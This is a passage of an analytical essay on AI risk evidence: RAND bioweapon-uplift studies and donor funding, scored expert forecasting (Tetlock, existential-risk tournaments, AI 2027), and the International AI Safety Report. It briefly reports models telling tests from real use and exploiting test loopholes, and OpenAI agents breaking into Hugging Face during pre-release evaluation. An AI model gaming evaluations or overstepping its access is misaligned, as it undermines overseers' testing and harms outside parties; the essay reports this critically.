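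RAND's experiment had the comparison group that 1a3orn wanted. The experiment was not a response to the essay, since the teams were already at work in August 2023. RAND had received more of Coefficient's money than any of the groups 1a3orn named, yet the experiment's design allowed for a result that contradicted the donor's fears.

### RAND's later paper

In RAND's next well-known contribution, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in June 2025 that, by contrast, existing safety assessments underestimate the danger. RAND published the final version on 31 December as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

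Brent and McKelvey argue from historical cases that motivated people have used written instructions to overcome a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and find hard to put into words. Many assessments treat this lack as a barrier that a chatbot can't remove. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult piece of laboratory work and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

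This contradicts the 2024 experiment less than the titles suggest, because Mouton and colleagues measured how well teams planned, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether models gave correct advice. Correct advice does not show uplift, though, because nobody in the later study tried to do the work, with or without a model. The experiments that 1a3orn criticised have the same gap. The later study's historical cases, if anything, weaken the claim in its title, because if determined people managed with written instructions before chatbots existed, a chatbot may not add much.

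RAND published the paper in its "expert insights" series, which presents perspectives on policy issues. That description is fair, and more modest than the paper's title. McKelvey's concern was not new either. He had co-written a comment in Nature, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). That comment also appeared after Coefficient's first gifts to RAND, so it doesn't show whether he held the view before then.

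### Novices in a laboratory and a company's thresholds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested the argument about tacit knowledge in a laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is much stronger evidence than twelve teams writing plans, but it still has limits. If it split the novices evenly, each group had about 76 people. If half of one group completed a task, the other group's success rate would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily miss a benefit of 10 points. We also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, whom a good model may help most.

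AI companies also judge their own models. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

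These judgements allow a rough check on a claim that 1a3orn had good reason to distrust. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that AI systems might well fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless companies added safeguards. Three years later Anthropic was treating one of its models as past the lower threshold, which suggests that Amodei was at least right about the direction of progress. But he gave no probability, and Anthropic is judging its own forecast. The novices' results don't contradict Anthropic, because Claude Opus 5.5 is about a year newer than the models the novices used.

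### How old the models were

Every one of these studies described models that companies had already replaced, or soon would.

| Study | Models tested | Published | Age of the models at publication | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | January 2024 | About 5 months | Teams with only the internet |
| Brent and McKelvey | 2024 | June 2025, final version December 2025 | At least 5 months, then at least a year | None |
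| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months | Novices without AI help |

Some of this delay comes from doing the work properly. RAND's teams needed seven weeks just to write their plans, and grading and review came after that. But judging by the table, more rigorous studies do not seem to have always taken longer. Brent and McKelvey's study needed no volunteers or laboratory, yet its models were older at publication than those in the other studies. It described them as "contemporary", which was an overstatement by the time RAND published it on the last day of 2025.

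If models are improving, an old null result does more harm than an old alarming one, because readers may take the null result as reassurance about models that nobody tested. Mouton and colleagues dated their findings to summer 2023 and warned that later models might do better. Walsh quoted a sentence from RAND that has no date, and readers are more likely to see a short quotation than a long report.

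Corrections were uneven. The SecureBio team revised its second paper on 1 November 2023, after critics objected to its lack of a comparison group and its use of a model with extra training on virology papers. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the new version stated that the extra training had made no real difference but reported no experiment showing this. The researcher who answered 1a3orn said the team was considering adding a comparison group after the study was done. GovAI returned to the subject with Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on how to estimate risk from tests of what a model can do, which is the step GovAI's critics had found missing. The report went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

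RAND has kept testing newer systems. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied seven AI agents, partly to see whether they could operate specialised biology software. They found that the agents could manage the first steps, which might lower the expertise users need, and recommended more targeted tests. Their co-authors included Ella Guest, one of the three researchers on the 2024 experiment. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects biologists to start sending their questions to agents that call on many such tools at once. If they do, a trial of chatbots alone would be testing the wrong systems.

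### What the donor got

The main evidence against donor influence is the 2024 experiment, which produced a null result that RAND publicised. RAND had published the design in a separate report in 2023, which made it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. Alstott, whose recommendations to the Senate matched the executive order, oversaw the programme that included the experiment, and Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for emphasising the importance of the subject. Alstott and Matheny had as much reason as anyone at RAND to hope for a finding that justified their advice.

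Readers can still make too much of this. The null result concerned models that were already ageing, and the report ended by recommending larger studies and regular testing, as a worried donor would. Mouton and colleagues presented their work as furthering the tests that the executive order required of companies. RAND had helped to write that order, so it had an interest in more testing whatever the experiment found. A finding that nobody needed to test models for biological risk would have been much harder for RAND to publish, though the 2024 data could not have supported one anyway.

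RAND's defenders could say that its independence comes from its review process and government contracts, not from its donors' restraint. The review of the 2024 report was substantial. Mouton and colleagues name three peer reviewers, including a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, and cite a detailed review by Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown. Two of the three peer reviewers worked for RAND at least part-time, but the paper had a clear method, so a competent reader could find mistakes in it. This kind of review is probably better for catching a wrong p-value than for judging whether a study's design can support its title, and the paper by Brent and McKelvey, which had no comparison group, was published with its title unchanged.

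The government money is a better explanation for RAND as a whole than for its work on AI. Without Coefficient's money, RAND would lose a few per cent of its income, but its technology programme might lose a far larger share, and the people who would lose their jobs are the ones who write about AI. The government also had no obvious interest in a reassuring result in January 2024, because the Biden administration had just told companies to test their models for biological risk. Mouton and colleagues disappointed both funders, which reflects well on the researchers and reviewers more than on the funding.

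The money probably did influence which subjects RAND studied and who was available when the White House wanted help. RAND had a research fund and a training programme for AI policy because Coefficient paid for them. Norway's money had likewise led CSIS to study the Arctic.

Outsiders could test this better if RAND named the donors who paid for each report. The 2024 report lists only "RAND supporters" and income from operations as its funding sources, while Coefficient's grant pages give dates, amounts and purposes. With donors named, outsiders could compare the AI papers that Coefficient's gifts supported with those that federal agencies commissioned, and see whether the first group reported greater risk from the same models.

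## Expert forecasts that were scored, in politics and in AI

Experiments can measure what a chatbot does today, but governments still rely on experts to judge what will happen next, and they seldom know how good those experts' earlier judgements were. Politics has an unusually long record of scored forecasts. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for predictions that he could check later. He continued for about twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

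### Eighty-two thousand predictions

Tetlock's 284 participants made their living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how Tetlock questioned them. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, keeping its position or strengthening it. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, so an expert who expected losses might give that outcome 7 points, no change 2 and gains 1. The Journal of Accountancy gives the total as 82,361 predictions, or 290 a person. This is consistent with each person answering nearly a hundred questions, if the number given to each outcome counts as a separate prediction.

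A fair scoring rule must not reward experts for stating probabilities they don't believe. Tetlock used a version of the Brier score, which meets this test. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who gives an event a 90% chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

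Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the expert says q. The expert's average score will be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the expert controls only (q − p)², which is zero when the stated probability is the true one. Overconfidence therefore worsens the score. An expert who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time scores 0.25 on average, no better than someone who says 50% about everything.

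A good score takes two skills, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

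Tetlock's experts forecast badly. Marquette University Law School describes them as slightly better than random guessing, and says that doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock, wrote that they picked the right one of three answers less than 33% of the time, which would be worse than chance. The two summaries don't quite agree, but both put the experts very close to chance. Bakadesuyo's *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012) quotes a book that says they did far worse than statistical models, and better outside their own subjects than inside them. They also struggled to beat simple rules that require no knowledge of politics, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue.

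The questions may explain part of this. If each range for economic growth is equally likely, a well-informed economist often can't do much better than giving each the same probability. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, but he objects when they act as if they were also good at forecasting.

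### Experts on television

The experts whom journalists called most often did worse than the obscure ones. Tetlock also found that it mattered how people thought, so Marquette goes too far in calling fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy. The experts he called foxes, who use many small theories and change their minds more easily, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big theory. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review by the critic Louis Menand, who reports that accuracy also fell as self-confidence rose and, past a certain point, as knowledge increased.

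Tetlock's explanation is that hedgehogs, the experts with one theory, make better television. They can give a producer a clear story in thirty seconds, while foxes keep adding qualifications. He told Wharton's interviewer that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. His example was the 2016 American election, in which the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. When she lost, a 70% forecast scored 0.49 and a 95% forecast 0.90. One election proves little, since both groups expected her to win, but it shows how much extra confidence worsens the score when a forecast is wrong.

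Nobody kept score of experts' forecasts until Tetlock's project. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* sets out, then rejects, the argument that competition for the attention of demanding editors should eliminate experts with poor records. That argument needs somebody to keep score, as does James McGann's claim that reputation keeps think tanks honest. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) quotes Tetlock's suggestion that experts, the media and the public may be locked in a "symbiotic triangle", in which the expert gets paid, the programme gets viewers, and the viewers get someone who sounds sure.

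Press accounts of the book usually give the direction of the link between fame and accuracy but not its size, so they are weak grounds for assuming that any particular pundit is worse than an unknown colleague. The cause is also uncertain. Producers may pick people who are already overconfident, or years of interviews may make careful people overconfident. As with donors and think tanks, the only way to tell which is to compare each expert's forecasts from before and after they became famous.

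Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that although foxes are more accurate on average, hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years. An average gives every question equal weight. A government worried about catastrophes might prefer an adviser who is often wrong about elections but sees a war coming, though it can't tell beforehand which hedgehog that will be.

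### A tournament on human extinction

Later tournaments identified some people who forecast politics well. These superforecasters beat other participants by a wide margin on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Their success raised the possibility of asking them about AI and other threats to humanity. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments suit these questions badly, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

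They responded by making participants argue as well as forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of Tetlock's research and takes money from Coefficient Giving, organised it. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate, so even participants who cared only about winning had a reason to share good arguments.

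Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

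They suspect that people look for evidence confirming their existing views when there is no danger of an embarrassing result. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The same explanation could apply to the superforecasters, who had built their reputations on questions with quick answers and no longer had that check.

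### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
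| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, where lower is better. Both scores are very poor, and a forecast of 50% would have done much better. The specialists were less wrong on all four measures, but three of these track the same wave of improvement in language models. Their lead is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since they may have been less wrong about only one thing.

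Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time they were further off. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology in their own field, and in AI this happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

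Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the average participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Tetlock had found a similar result in politics. The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicted no change would score well on all of those questions but miss the Olympiad gold medal, which mattered more than most of them.

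The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. They did so again in his follow-up for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters in those contests, but less than the forecasters in the tournament, so neither group has been consistently more accurate.

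### A panel that answers every month

The institute's next project collects forecasts more often, so that more of them can be checked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025 and will run until 2028, with a survey roughly every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and CSET. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys.

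People who work in the AI industry don't appear to predict faster progress than everyone else, though one would expect them to if their jobs shaped their forecasts. The institute compared the expert groups two at a time on questions where a higher number meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of the industry experts worked for one of the five leading companies, and the heads of those companies predict much faster progress than the panel does.

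In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that systems better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027. He gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecast. Elon Musk put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. His forecast will score close to 0 if he is right and close to 1 if he is wrong, provided people can agree on how to measure the outcome.

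LEAP's first report wrongly stated that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled that scenario. An expected share is different from a probability, just as a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote has a much better than 55% chance of winning. Readers on an online forum noticed the error, and the institute corrected the report and its summary within about two weeks.

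Asking what the panel will think is a way to settle questions that have no official answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. But an expert who knows the other panellists are cautious should give a number lower than their own estimate. The question could also resolve wrongly if the whole panel were too slow to recognise a change.

In the panel's second wave, in August and September 2025, the median expert put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics with a $1 million prize each, at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that optimists often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The problem was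 later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. Sceptics mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A 10% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect. The company with an interest in sounding impressive had been nearly right about the date, though its rival OpenAI solved the problem first, and the neutral institution had been wrong. The score may overstate the error of some sceptics. They pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award,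 so they may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than when the problem would be solved.

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, experts forecast the longest software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Experts had also been too cautious in the fourth wave, when their median forecast for a coding benchmark in 2026 was 14% and a model soon scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

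Panellists change their minds, but slowly. The eighth wave repeated a question from the first, asking panellists to rate AI's importance in 2040 against that of earlier technologies on a scale of ten. Experts who answered both times moved up by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. The superforecasters had started lower, so the gap narrowed.

### A biological threshold that models had already reached

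In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published forecasts from 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters on how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, a danger RAND had also studied. The median specialist put the yearly chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Specialists expected models to reach that level around 2030, but tests showed that a model had reached it in early 2025.

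The forecast doesn't show that the specialists now put the yearly risk at 1.5%, five times their earlier estimate. They may have been picturing a model in 2030, with all its other abilities, and the same test result in 2025 might have worried them less. Also, the troubleshooting test measures knowledge, and the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from models released after that result. The forecast of the date was wrong by about five years, but nobody can tell whether the risk estimate was wrong, because a year without an epidemic is almost as likely at a yearly risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%.

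An error like this matters more than a missed benchmark, because a government that followed the best advice available and planned to introduce safeguards shortly before 2030 would have been years late.

### AI 2027 and its authors' marks

Few forecasts of AI have attracted as much attention as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and builds superhuman AI during 2027, with one ending in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, recommended him because his 2021 blog post had predicted the next few years fairly well, but Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, one of the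 co-authors.

Detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to be true. If a scenario has 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Eli Lifland, another co-author, acknowledged this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The title also caused confusion. When the story came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, meaning they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. A later or vaguer date in the title would have been more accurate but would probably have drawn less attention.

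In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then compared the story with what had happened and published a spreadsheet of their numerical predictions, which very few think tanks do.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
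| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and said that most of the other predictions were on track. In a note added in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 72% when they wrote. They expected it to rise by 13 points, and it rose by 2.5. Other people who follow AI closely also overestimated its progress. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the true figure was 81%.

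Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own predictions and could have chosen a flattering method, but mostly did not. The median over their 15 individual predictions would have given 84%, but 7 of them concerned computing power, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure. They also disclosed that a graph published with the story contained an error. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory they said they should have drawn, and 0.66 times as fast as the one they published.

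The grades for the written predictions depend more on judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one prediction, about how companies train models to follow a written list of principles, was already true in April 2025. The story also said that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on their users unprompted. The chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a potential counterexample but leave the question open, because users had partly prompted it. A reader of their post asked how they could grade their prediction about the leading company's head start without saying which company was in the lead. None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them or use them to tell whether the authors are well calibrated.

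Their forecasts for later years have moved in both directions. During 2025 they moved their dates later, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

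The main reason was an estimate by METR, the AI testing organisation, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put events five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance.

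This was about as much of a surprise as the Olympiad had been to the superforecasters. It also came from a single estimate, partly a guess, for which METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause. None of this makes the forecast wrong, but they now have a policy to promote as well as a prediction to defend. A story running at 75% of its predicted pace is also hard to reconcile with a world five months ahead of it. The first figure averages many measures and the second depends on one, and readers will tend to remember whichever supports their view.

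The authors are hard to classify by Tetlock's standards. They have a single dramatic theory that gets a lot of publicity, which is typical of a hedgehog, but they also make frequent revisions in both directions and give reasons, as he would expect of a fox.

### What a good score is worth

The tournament tested whether people who forecast well in the short run can be trusted about the long run. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Short-run skill may not help people judge such risks, or 38 questions, many about unlikely events, may be too few to show who forecasts well.

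Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, which benchmarks don't measure. Even if the specialists forecast AI progress better because they understood the technology better, they could still be wrong about the danger, because it depends on how people use AI, how well safeguards work and what the systems try to do. Similarly, someone who had perfectly predicted the pace of nuclear physics in 1940 would not have known whether deterrence would hold.

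Waiting will not settle the argument either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of still being here in 2100, and the AI specialists gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, so someone who began with equal confidence in both groups would end up about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' good record in politics did not keep them from misjudging AI. They probably did well in politics by starting from how often similar events had happened before, but an AI winning at the Olympiad had no similar events to start from. They seem to have learned from this. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

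The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence that the specialists understood the speed of progress better, but it would not settle whether they were right to be more afraid.

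## The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the pace of publication

Few ministers have time to compare panels of forecasters, so governments have asked scientists to sum up the evidence on AI for them. The best-known attempt is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

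### The chair, the panel and the paymaster

Britain pays for the report, and the government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat. The money goes to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, which hires the writers. The government's purchasing office, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2024), gave Mila a £200,000 contract without inviting other bids. In *International Resource* (2025), the science department, DSIT, announced a further £720,000 for the 2026 edition, again without competition, explaining that the writers had to answer to Bengio and that only his own institute could arrange this. Shared among more than 30 writers, £720,000 would come to less than £24,000 each even if it paid for nothing else, so most of them probably depend on another employer.

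The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing it. The chair chooses the writers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. Governments and international bodies nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but can't block them. The chair seeks the panel's agreement. If that fails, he decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

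Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The advisory panel, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read the whole text. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the civil society reviewers included RAND and GovAI, which have both taken money from Coefficient Giving. The edition lists its writers' employers, including GovAI and Epoch AI, but an employer's name doesn't show who funds it. Two prominent sceptics of AI catastrophe, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, also took part, so the chair did not pick only people who agree with him.

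The rules forbid policy recommendations in the report. They don't give a reason, but China, India and the European Union would be unlikely to accept the same recommendations, and the report is of little use unless officials in all three are willing to read it.

The report is neutral on policy, but its chair still chooses the subjects. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise from the most advanced AI. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included, and leaves them to other bodies. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest. That is reasonable, but a minister who reads only this report will learn much more about losing control of AI than about biased hiring software. Deborah Raji feared the same imbalance in Congress.

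### Statements that aged quickly

The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The two figures may be based on slightly different definitions of "reliably", but that could hardly explain a sixfold difference in three months.

The edition's example of progress in mathematics was gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Seven months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

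The edition also warned that testing models before release had become harder, because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected. The warning was sound, but in July OpenAI's agents caused harm before release, breaking into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

Bengio's team published two brief Key Updates to shorten the wait between editions. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). That was little more than two months before the February 2026 edition, so it did not help readers who were still relying on that edition in the summer of 2026.

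A page near the front of the 2026 edition lists the main developments since the previous edition, and notes that a year earlier agents could reliably manage only programming tasks of under 10 minutes. The list is useful, but it doesn't assess whether the 2025 edition anticipated the change. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo's scoring of *AI 2027* showed readers how far off the forecasts were and in which direction.

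### A race to publish proteins

The best evidence that publishing faster can harm research comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025) chose this field for *Race to the Bottom* because scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which measures how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data, and policy reports have no comparable measure.

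The scientist who publishes a protein structure first gets most of the credit. Rivals work in secret, so nobody knows how long they can spend improving a result before somebody else publishes. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would do their most rushed work on the most important proteins.

To test this, they estimated how often each structure would be cited, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's source organism and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of estimated citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Scientists working on the promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race, finished more than two months sooner, and produced structures about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would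 move an average structure from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

Promising proteins might be harder to map. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which reduced the estimate by only about 10%. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as many proteins as possible and have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups should have done as badly as other teams on promising proteins.

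| | University and company scientists | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Time spent on promising proteins, compared with unpromising ones | About 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more |
| Quality of promising structures, compared with unpromising ones | About 0.7 standard deviations lower | About 0.3 standard deviations lower |

Competition would then explain the remaining gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein call this a conservative estimate, because the genomics groups publish some papers and may also feel some pressure to race.

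On average, the genomics groups released a structure more than a year sooner than other scientists, partly because they usually didn't write a paper to go with it. Speed did less harm when scientists weren't cutting their work short to beat a rival.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with preliminary results. They told some that a rival team was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4% overall and 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments or running new ones. People may not admit to skipping checks, so the true drop could be larger.

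Later scientists repaired most of the damage by working out the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, more than careful work would have cost the first time.

### From proteins to policy reports

Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other sciences and concluded that the problem is not unique to structural biology. Policy analysts race too, though usually for attention rather than scientific credit. A report published after a vote loses most of its readers, which is one reason conservative think tanks timed their attacks on climate policy to bills in Congress. The pressure to publish quickly should be greatest on subjects widely considered important, which now include AI risk.

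The size of the effect can't be carried over to policy reports, because nobody can measure their quality to a fraction of a standard deviation. The damage may also last longer. A drug company that needs a better protein structure will pay for one, but nobody has much reason to redo a hurried report on a bill that has already passed.

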